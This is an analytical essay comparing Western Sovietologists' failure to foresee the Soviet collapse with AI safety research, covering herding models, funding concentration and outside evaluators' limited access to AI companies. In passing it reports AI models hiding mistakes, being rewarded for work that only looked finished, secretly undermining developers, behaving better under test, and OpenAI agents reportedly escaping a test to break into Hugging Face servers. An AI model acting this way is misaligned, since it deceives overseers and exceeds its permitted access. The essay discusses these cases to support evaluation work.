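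Kuran cites a survey of East Germans that the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, conducted a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. The institute asked whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Five percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so quickly, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. Some of those surprised may have expected a violent revolution, which the question did not cover. Even so, it is hard to blame foreign academics for failing to foresee what most East Germans did not foresee themselves.

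### How far this excuses the specialists

If revolutions are unpredictable, as Kuran argues, Soviet specialists can be excused for missing the date of the collapse but not for being confident that the state would last. Specialists who understood preference falsification could not have told which row of the table described the Soviet Union, but they would have known that it might be the second. They could have said that open support is weak evidence of real support in a country that punishes dissent, and that its government can therefore fall suddenly. Nobody needed Kuran's mathematics to see this, since Bernard Levin's 1977 forecast had already assumed that officials were hiding their doubts.

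The excuse is also weaker for later forecasts. Glasnost had made many preferences public by 1990, yet specialists such as Jerry Hough still forecast continuity.

Kuran's example may also exaggerate how much depends on one person. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a similar example in 1978, with 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99. All 100 join in, but if the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person acts. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, objected that real people do not follow their thresholds exactly. In their model, someone whose threshold is ten percentage points away from being met has about a 12 percent chance of joining anyway.

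They simulated 100 groups of 100 people, with thresholds drawn at random from the same distribution. When people followed their thresholds exactly, almost everyone joined in about a quarter of the groups, and the other groups stalled. When people made occasional errors, averaging 3 percent, practically every group reached full participation within 25 steps. The errors made the outcome more predictable because someone would join by mistake where the group would otherwise have stalled. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation in only ten steps, but groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as they were without errors.

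This is a good objection to an example with ten people, since the Soviet Union had almost 290 million. But Macy and Evtushenko knew the distribution of thresholds in their simulation because they had chosen it, while no Sovietologist knew the real one. People in the simulation could also join and leave without penalty, while a Soviet citizen who protested too early might go to prison. In some groups with too few instigators, random behaviour had the opposite effect and made the outcome harder to predict, because participation sometimes spread through groups that would otherwise have stayed quiet. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that the Soviet collapse may have been a surprise of this kind.

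A more serious weakness is that Kuran's theory can fit almost any outcome, because after the fact it can attribute a government's fall to low thresholds or its survival to high ones. The theory gives a reason to expect surprises but no way to estimate how likely one is in a given country.

In 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* published Kuran's *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* alongside an essay by Randall Collins. Collins thought that a good theory and accurate data made prediction possible, and gave his own Soviet forecast as an example. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Collins had described a strain that built up over decades, while Kuran explained why nobody can tell when such a strain will lead to mass protests.

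Kuran's model may apply to experts as well as to the people they study. If specialists with doubts keep quiet because their colleagues seem certain, a field can look unanimous when it is not. Published work would then be a poor guide to what specialists believe, and an anonymous survey would be a better one.

### Agreeing too early

Honest people can also go wrong together. In his review *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives an example with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles and then announces in turn which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose the first three people all say red, and the fourth has drawn two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so the first and fourth draws together contain at least as many reds as blues. The second announcement makes red slightly more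 likely, so the fourth person also says red. Everyone afterwards reasons in the same way.

If the first person's draw was unlucky, the whole group can be wrong even though their combined draws point to blue. Groups in laboratory experiments largely behave like this, although some people trust their own draw, which gives those after them new information. The example assumes that people hear each other's conclusions but not the evidence behind them, so it describes investors or voters better than scientists, who publish data.

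Sharing all the evidence does not remove the problem. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, which everyone understands, and a new one that is in fact better. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

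By bad luck, both tests come out slightly against the new treatment. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment was better and 0.6 if it was worse, so each multiplies the odds in its favour by two-thirds. After all four researchers have seen both results, even the most optimistic gives the new treatment only a 0.46 probability of being better. Nobody tests it again, and further work on the old treatment cannot reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their probability would have stayed at about 0.56 and they would have run another test. When the new treatment is better, the chance of two such misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

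Zollman then simulated larger groups in which researchers saw either everyone's results or, when arranged in a ring, only those of their two neighbours. With ten researchers and a new treatment that works 50.1 percent of the time against 50 percent for the old one, full sharing leads to the right answer in about 89 percent of runs and the ring in about 97 percent. Misleading results spread more slowly around a ring, so somebody is usually still testing the better treatment when more reliable results arrive. Accurate results also spread more slowly, so the ring takes much longer to agree.

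*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with other numbers. When the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points, and at 52.5 percent it disappeared. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original treatments, full sharing succeeded in 99.12 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring always succeeded but took 1,977. The advantage of limited communication is confined to small groups with little data and two options that are hard to tell apart. If some members are campaigners who never change their minds, well-connected groups do better. Zollman says in his 2025 review that there is no simple relationship between how a network is arranged and what its members come to believe.

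The model is useful here mainly for its assumption that work on the old treatment gives no information about the new one. Similarly, research on how the Soviet state held together produced little evidence about how it might collapse. Once nearly everyone in a field works on one question, they stop producing the evidence that could change their minds, however freely they share their findings. It would be wrong to conclude from the model that Sovietologists shared too much. Keeping a few people working on the unpopular question would help more than limiting communication.

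There is evidence that leading scientists can discourage such work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the research fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with the fields of similar scientists who were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published much less in the field, while other scientists published a little over 8 percent more. The additional papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

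Few of the dead scientists had controlled journals or grants, so most outsiders had probably stayed away without anyone blocking them. Their reluctance seems to have kept useful work out of the field, judging by how often other scientists later cited the newcomers. But citations do not show that the old view was wrong, and the effect is modest. The study also covers only the life sciences, where a newcomer can run an experiment to challenge an established scientist. An outsider who disagreed with the leading Sovietologists in 1980 had no comparable way to prove them wrong.

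### Funding that selects methods

A funder can change what a field concludes without changing any researcher's opinion. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), by the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, shows how this can happen, using a simulation and a case from medicine. In the 1970s and 1980s, many heart specialists judged drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, because they believed this would prevent deaths. Drug companies supported research that used this measure, and the drugs did suppress the heartbeats. But a large trial later found that 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

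In Holman and Bruner's simulation, scientists use different methods, and productive scientists have more influence on the next generation. Companies can therefore influence a field without bribing anyone, by funding researchers whose honest methods favour their products so that they can do more work.

This can add up quickly. Suppose 100 researchers study whether governments are stable. Half of them study institutions, and 80 percent of their papers conclude that the government is stable. The other half study death rates, and 40 percent of their papers reach that conclusion. Everyone publishes one paper a year. A funder who likes the study of institutions then pays for assistants for those researchers, which doubles their output. When researchers retire, universities hire replacements for each method in proportion to the papers it has produced.

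| | Researchers studying institutions | Researchers studying death rates | Papers concluding "stable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 50 | 50 | 60% |
| Funding begins | 50 | 50 | 67% |
| One generation later | 67 | 33 | 72% |
| Two generations later | 80 | 20 | 76% |

Nobody in the example changes their mind, their method or a result. Someone who reads the whole literature will still become more confident that governments are stable, even though the governments are no more stable than before.

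The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. If the money raised output by 20 percent instead of doubling it, 59 of the 100 researchers would be studying institutions after two generations, not 80. If universities kept the two groups equal, the share of papers concluding "stable" would stop at 67 percent. A careful reader could also compare the methods instead of counting papers. The example shows that funding can change a field's conclusions, but not that it makes them less accurate. If studying institutions were the better method, the same process would make the field more accurate.

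Holman and Bruner also found that independent money can make matters worse. A public agency that rewards merit will tend to choose researchers with long publication lists, some of which industry helped to build. An independent funder therefore has to consider which methods are missing as well as who is productive. This is relevant to Soviet studies, where foundations and the military backed behavioural science, and to AI safety research if a few funders have similar tastes.

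Medicine has the best measurements of how study results vary with sponsorship. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would.

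The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random and keeping track of them, and they were better at concealing who received which treatment. Checking each study for common faults would therefore not have revealed the reason for the difference. Companies may choose weak rival treatments for comparison or leave disappointing studies unpublished. They may also pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case some of the difference reflects better drugs.

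One finding in the review does not fit an account in which all the researchers were honest. Conclusions agreed with results less often in the sponsored studies, which suggests that some authors made their findings sound better than they were. The review compares existing studies, whose sponsors were not assigned at random. It shows a consistent connection between sponsors and outcomes in one field, but it does not separate the selection of methods from the choice of wording. The size of that connection may be quite different in a field without products to sell.

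### Selective sharing of honest results

Even when every study is honest, someone can mislead people by choosing which ones to show them. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), with the tobacco industry's campaigns in mind. To a network like Zollman's, they added policymakers, who read research but do none, and a propagandist, who wants the policymakers to believe the wrong answer. The propagandist shows them only genuine studies whose results favour that answer by chance. The policymakers can become convinced of it even when the scientists agree on the right one.

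Selective sharing works best when studies are small. Suppose a new treatment works for 55 percent of patients and the old one for 50 percent, and researchers test the new one on 1,000 patients in total. A study is misleading if the new treatment works for fewer than half of its patients. This happens in about 26 percent of ten-patient studies, so if researchers run 100 of them, the propagandist can expect about 26 to share. It happens in about 13 percent of 100-patient studies, so the propagandist can expect one or two out of ten. If researchers put all 1,000 patients in one study, the chance that it is misleading is less than one in a thousand. The total evidence is the same in each case, and a policymaker who saw all of it would almost certainly conclude that the new treatment is better.

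The model's main weakness is its assumption that policymakers treat the propagandist's selection of studies as a fair sample. Real officials often know who is lobbying them and can ask for the other studies. Selective sharing fails if they completely distrust the propagandist, and works better if the propagandist looks neutral or if outsiders don't know how many studies there were. Publicly listing studies before their results are known would remove much of the propagandist's advantage.

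Selective sharing is a weak explanation for the mistakes of specialists on the Soviet Union. The Soviet government chose what to publish, but the specialists knew that and distrusted Soviet statistics. Selective sharing is a better explanation when the owner of the thing being studied runs most of the tests and outsiders see only some of the results, as can happen with AI models inside companies.

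### Sharing the same AI tools

Researchers who never read each other's work can still end up with similar approaches if they use the same tools. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates communities of 100 researchers looking for the best way to study a problem. A research strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain kind of data. In the main simulations, the value of each decision depends on nine of the others, so changing one decision can spoil several that worked well together.

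Each researcher can evaluate only some of the 20 decisions alone. In each round, a researcher may copy a more successful neighbour, try changing one decision, or ask an AI tool. For ten of the decisions, the tool recommends whatever the most successful researcher in the whole community is currently doing. Researchers adopt a change only if it improves their own results. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and compared it with the same community without AI.

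The tool reduced the diversity of strategies during the search by 25 percent on average. Moderate use still improved the community's final results when the ten decisions covered by the tool were largely independent of the other ten, because researchers could copy a good solution to half of the problem without disrupting the rest. When the two halves depended heavily on each other, the tool helped little at best, and heavy use made results worse.

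One cause was premature agreement, much as in Zollman's model. Everyone moved towards the best strategy so far and stopped looking for a better one. The other was that researchers spent rounds considering advice that did not suit their situation instead of exploring. The tool left researchers slightly better off when they could evaluate only five decisions alone, because it filled gaps in their knowledge. Stronger communities, whose researchers could evaluate 15, got a fast start but often a worse final result.

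Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, a tool that picked at random from the most successful tenth of researchers, helped only when the two halves of the problem were fairly independent. The second, a tool that worked out the best single change for each researcher, helped under a much wider range of conditions, and at low rates of use it kept strategies as diverse as they were without AI. But this second tool had complete information about its user's choices and the exact effect of each possible change. A version that sometimes made mistakes did slightly worse but showed the same general pattern.

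The main result depends on the assumption that an AI tool has no knowledge of its own and repeats what the current leader does. A real AI model might suggest something that no researcher has tried. The communities without AI also ended up agreeing on a single strategy in nearly every run, so the simulation shows the effect of researchers agreeing sooner, not the effect of AI making a field uniform when it would otherwise have stayed diverse.

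The simulation also assumes that researchers know at once whether a change has improved their work, so bad advice sets them back only one round. This probably makes the tool look safer than it would be. Fazelpour and colleagues expect bad advice to do more harm in real science, where a poor method can look promising for years. This matters especially for AI safety researchers who use AI models as research assistants, because they often study harms that have not happened yet and cannot quickly check whether a method would prevent them.

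## Who gets access to AI models, and on what terms

An American who wanted to study in the Soviet Union needed Moscow's permission, whatever the subject. An AI safety researcher needs a company's permission only for some questions. Anyone can test how ChatGPT answers a medical question, but only OpenAI can show an outsider how a model behaved halfway through its training, or what OpenAI's own staff use it for.

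### Five levels of access

| Level | What the researcher can use | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | A chatbot or other application, as customers get it | How the finished system treats ordinary users | Whether an answer comes from the model or from filters around it |
| Programming interface | Automated requests to the model | How often a behaviour occurs and what changes the rate | Why the model behaves that way |
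| Model internals | The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal computations | What information the model is using as it works | How training produced the behaviour |
| Training records | Saved earlier versions, training data and test results | When a behaviour appeared and what the training rewarded | What the model does once staff start using it |
| Internal deployments | Models at work inside the company, monitoring records and staff | What models do with real permissions, and whether anyone would notice | Whatever the company does not record or disclose |

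Suppose a model hides a mistake in one of every 500 programming tasks. Someone using the public product would probably never notice. A researcher with API access could run 5,000 tasks, expect about ten cases, and then vary the instructions to see what changes the rate. The model's internals might show whether it had registered the mistake before hiding it. Training records might show that it was rewarded for work that only looked finished. Only records of internal use could show whether it had already hidden mistakes in the company's own software.

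Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is often too late. Apollo is an outside evaluator that looks for models working secretly against their developers. Such a model could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this deeper testing, but the argument can be judged separately from that interest.

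Access has grown, though not steadily. In the first half of 2023, the nonprofit evaluator METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that METR seemed to have had no special access since, although many safety researchers assumed that such testing had become routine. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, however, reports that outside groups have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. Both accounts can be true, because a company may invite some evaluators and not others.

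By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it marks, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

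### The pull of industry

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to study the most advanced models. Some feel their work is less relevant if they can't study those models. Their belief about access is partly wrong, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do. But researchers may still choose where to work based on it, just as applicants for the Soviet exchanges avoided subjects they expected Moscow to refuse.

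A researcher who joins a company gives up some control over publication. One former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers for anything unflattering. He said that people avoided projects they did not expect to pass review. He also thought it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspected that this would be harder now.

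These are two people's recollections of one company, but projects that nobody starts leave little other evidence.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic compared the arrangement to that of examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

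METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included some fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

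METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. That is believable, because a study of how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain information its rivals want. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders who might have preferred a different one have no way to argue for it.

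The terms did let METR report that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. After Anthropic published a risk report in August, METR also disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An evaluator worried about being invited back could easily have left out this disagreement.

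The blogger SE Gyges had rejected the whole idea two months earlier in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), concluding that METR is not. Gyges argued that METR has too few people and that any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wishes. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thought that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

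METR's funding partly addresses this. METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its November reports also show more independence than Gyges expected. The point about authority still stands, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic made its commitment to METR voluntarily and could withdraw it.

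METR also restricts information among its own staff. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or its developer, and they refer to the model by a codename. This is sensible protection against leaks, but it prevents their colleagues from checking the work for mistakes.

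### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Amodei's promise with a similar one on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the terms that OpenAI and the evaluators had made public.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
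|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with limits on talking to staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
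| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions of the nonprofit's access. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. It receives the report before publication and can ask for redactions. Transluce controls the rest of the text, takes no payment and will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

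The rule about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and these models can cause harm before the public knows they exist. If that model deceived its testers and the released models did not, the public report could describe only the released models' behaviour. The board committee would know about the deception, but other researchers could not use the finding. Transluce's list of declined requests will be valuable for the same reason as Byrnes's records of Soviet refusals. It will also have the same weakness, because it cannot include anything Transluce thought it pointless to request.

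Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask Apollo to delay publication. A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish that unless it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo can publish facts that nobody wrote down.

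Several researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Nobody could read the company's internal messages. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

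The evaluators have been frank about the limits of their access. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the agreement, and Apollo has since used that right. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo considers the terms too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

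In 1975, IREX advised young scholars to make the best of what Moscow offered. Apollo also accepted terms it thought inadequate, but it said so publicly while the work was still going on. This disclosure makes readers less likely to mistake a narrow study for a broad one, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The reported reason was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) describes the open letter in which they denied mishandling anything. They worried that OpenAI's statements had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been a normal part of the job.

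Chan (2026) reported both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not specify the information. Korbak said he was fired over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at the company Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

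The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because outsiders can't see the messages or the policies. Any company that gives evaluators access needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and people can break such rules with good intentions. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient.

The dismissals may affect other staff regardless of who was right. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators, according to NPR. If his successor is unsure what can be shared with evaluators, the safest course is to answer only the questions they ask. In the survey of China scholars, many more people had adjusted their work than had experienced direct interference, so the three dismissals could influence many other people. The letter shows that the researchers feared such an effect, but not that it has happened.

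### Independence by permission

A company can keep every promise it makes to outside researchers and still affect what they find. Meta's studies of the 2020 American election are a well-documented example. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments with consenting users. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance, and had the final say over the papers. Meta could object only on legal or privacy grounds.

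Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer and reported on it in *Science* in 2023. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called it "independence by permission" and advised against using the project as a model for other collaborations. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew far better than the academics what the company could measure, which gave Meta influence over which questions the academics thought to ask.

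In one of the experiments, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some Facebook users posts in chronological order for three months around the election, while others kept the algorithmic feed. The chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources, but it had no detectable effect on political polarisation. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against election misinformation during the same months. Those measures had reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed used for comparison. A reader could therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm limited misinformation, when the study had partly measured a temporary version of it.

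Meta ran the system the academics were studying and could change it during the study. This was a problem even though nobody censored them, and it did not require bad faith. An AI company can likewise update a model or its filters during an assessment, and a right to publish does not protect evaluators against that. They need a record of what the company changed and when, and someone inside the company who will tell them if the record is incomplete.

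### When the models do the research

AI safety researchers partly depend on the thing they are studying, because AI models now help them to analyse their data, as the Soviet Union did not do for Western scholars. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used its free access mostly for data analysis, so Anthropic's models helped to assess Anthropic. The company also relies on its models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress, perhaps 80 percent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

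How much this matters depends on whether a person can check the model's answer. A researcher who asks a model for an average can recalculate it. If the model searches 10,000 transcripts and flags 50 as suspicious, the researcher will probably read only those 50 and miss any problems in the rest. Reading a random sample of the others would catch common problems but could easily miss rare ones.

Asking models which projects to pursue would also be risky, because a model trained to agree with leading experts would probably learn any blind spot they shared. A panel of leading Sovietologists in 1980 might well have preferred a study of how the Politburo settled disputes to one of how the republics might leave the Soviet Union, and a model that copied their judgement would have given the same advice.

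Companies have also begun to use models as reviewers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the company's own risk report. A model can read far more of this material than six visitors can, and a company may trust it with messages it would not show to outsiders. But Anthropic both wrote the report and trained the reviewer. If the training left the model prone to overlook certain risks, its review will probably miss them too. A model that had learned to hide such risks would be worse still. A rival's model would be more independent, although companies that use similar data and training methods may produce models with similar gaps.

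### Where the comparison with Moscow is weakest

Unlike the Soviet Union, AI companies have competitors that gain by being more open. Altman made his promise of employee-like access in response to Anthropic's, and critics could then compare OpenAI's agreements with a rival's. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's models, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude. Anthropic had no commercial reason to want that result known. But competition also gives companies a reason for secrecy, and Anthropic cited it to explain its redactions.

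Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so researchers can study its internals, retrain it and publish the results without the developer's permission. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders. If that gap is typical, independent researchers can examine most abilities within a year of their first appearance. That is probably soon enough for studying how neural networks work in general, but it is too late for preventing harm from the newest models. Researchers also can't learn from the weights how staff at OpenAI or Anthropic use their own models.

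Public products provide a further check. Millions of customers try things that no evaluator would think of, and they can publish the results without asking anyone. By contrast, a visitor to Moscow could talk to only a few people, who took some risk by talking. But customers see only released models, and they notice rude or absurd answers more easily than subtly dishonest ones.

Company staff are also much freer to speak than Soviet officials were. Korbak, Wang and Balesni criticised OpenAI under their own names within days of the first report of their dismissal. But they did so after losing their jobs, and Transformer's source spoke only anonymously. Critics who are still employed have more recent knowledge, but they also have more to lose by speaking.

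Companies also sometimes publish their own failures. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The Next Web's report on the 133 million conversations that Anthropic ran without its bioweapon filters drew on one of Anthropic's own risk reports. Soviet officials, by contrast, manipulated figures even for their own superiors. The companies' disclosures are good evidence of the failures they describe, since a company has little reason to invent them. But they don't reliably show how many other failures there were, because the company still decides what to look for and, in most cases, what to publish.

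## Who pays for AI safety research

AI companies, philanthropists and governments pay for AI safety research. Philanthropists publish the most about what they spend. There are almost no figures for the companies, which may well spend more.

### What the published figures cover

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists thirteen philanthropic funders, including Manifund itself, which runs a website where donors fund projects in public. Manifund compiled the figures from grant lists, job adverts and private messages, and calls many of them best guesses.

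| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 | The funder's own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 3 | A guess, based on grants of over $130 million in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 | A target on a hiring page that Longview later removed |
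| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 | The funder's stated maximum |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100 million | 12 | A target in a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | 10 | Recommended grants |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | 11 | Mostly estimates |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million | 140 | |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund added up the 2025 grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly, and got $409 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training and recruitment. The same post puts the total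 at $168 million in 2024 and more than $1 billion in 2026.

Coefficient counts the whole of a grant in the year it commits the money, so a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, counts entirely towards 2026. Research will therefore grow more slowly than the totals suggest. Coefficient's public list also omits some large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation working on alignment.

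Other rows have different faults. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies SFF's recipients from their websites and attributes about $29 million of SFF's $34 million, or 86 percent, to AI. Manifund also counts some money twice, because some of the funders give to one another. Manifund's grants database, *Trace*, relies on guesses for funders that don't report their donations and uses AI software to assign most of its grants to causes.

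Manifund leaves out safety teams inside companies. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Anthropic has 5,300 employees, but that includes everyone from lawyers to salespeople. Even Anthropic might find it hard to say how many of them work on safety, because someone who makes Claude less likely to deceive customers is also improving a product. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company does safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

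Manifund also leaves out most government spending. Britain put £100 million into the forerunner of its AI institute in 2023, while Canada has committed about $37 million to its institute and Australia about $20 million. These sums cover several years, so they can't be added directly to the annual figures. Some of the money in government programmes comes from companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the British institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million.

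### The share of the largest funder

Coefficient provided 72 percent (409/566) of philanthropic grant money for AI safety research in 2025. In the 2026 estimates, its share falls to 54 percent, even though its giving more than doubles.

If the field also includes company teams and government institutes, the 2025 share is 409/(566 + x), where x is their spending in millions of dollars. The share falls to half when x is 252, and to 26 percent when x is 1,000. Five hundred company researchers costing half a million dollars each, including their computing power, would account for 250 of the 252. That is plausible, since Anthropic alone employs more than ten times as many people. Under this definition, an AI company may be the largest funder.

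Funding estimates depend on what counts as AI safety research. In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc estimated that outside funding for AI safety totaled $110–130 million in 2024, with about 60 percent coming from Coefficient. But Coefficient's own figure for that year is $168 million, more than his estimate for the whole field. Either the two counts cover different kinds of work or one of them is wrong.

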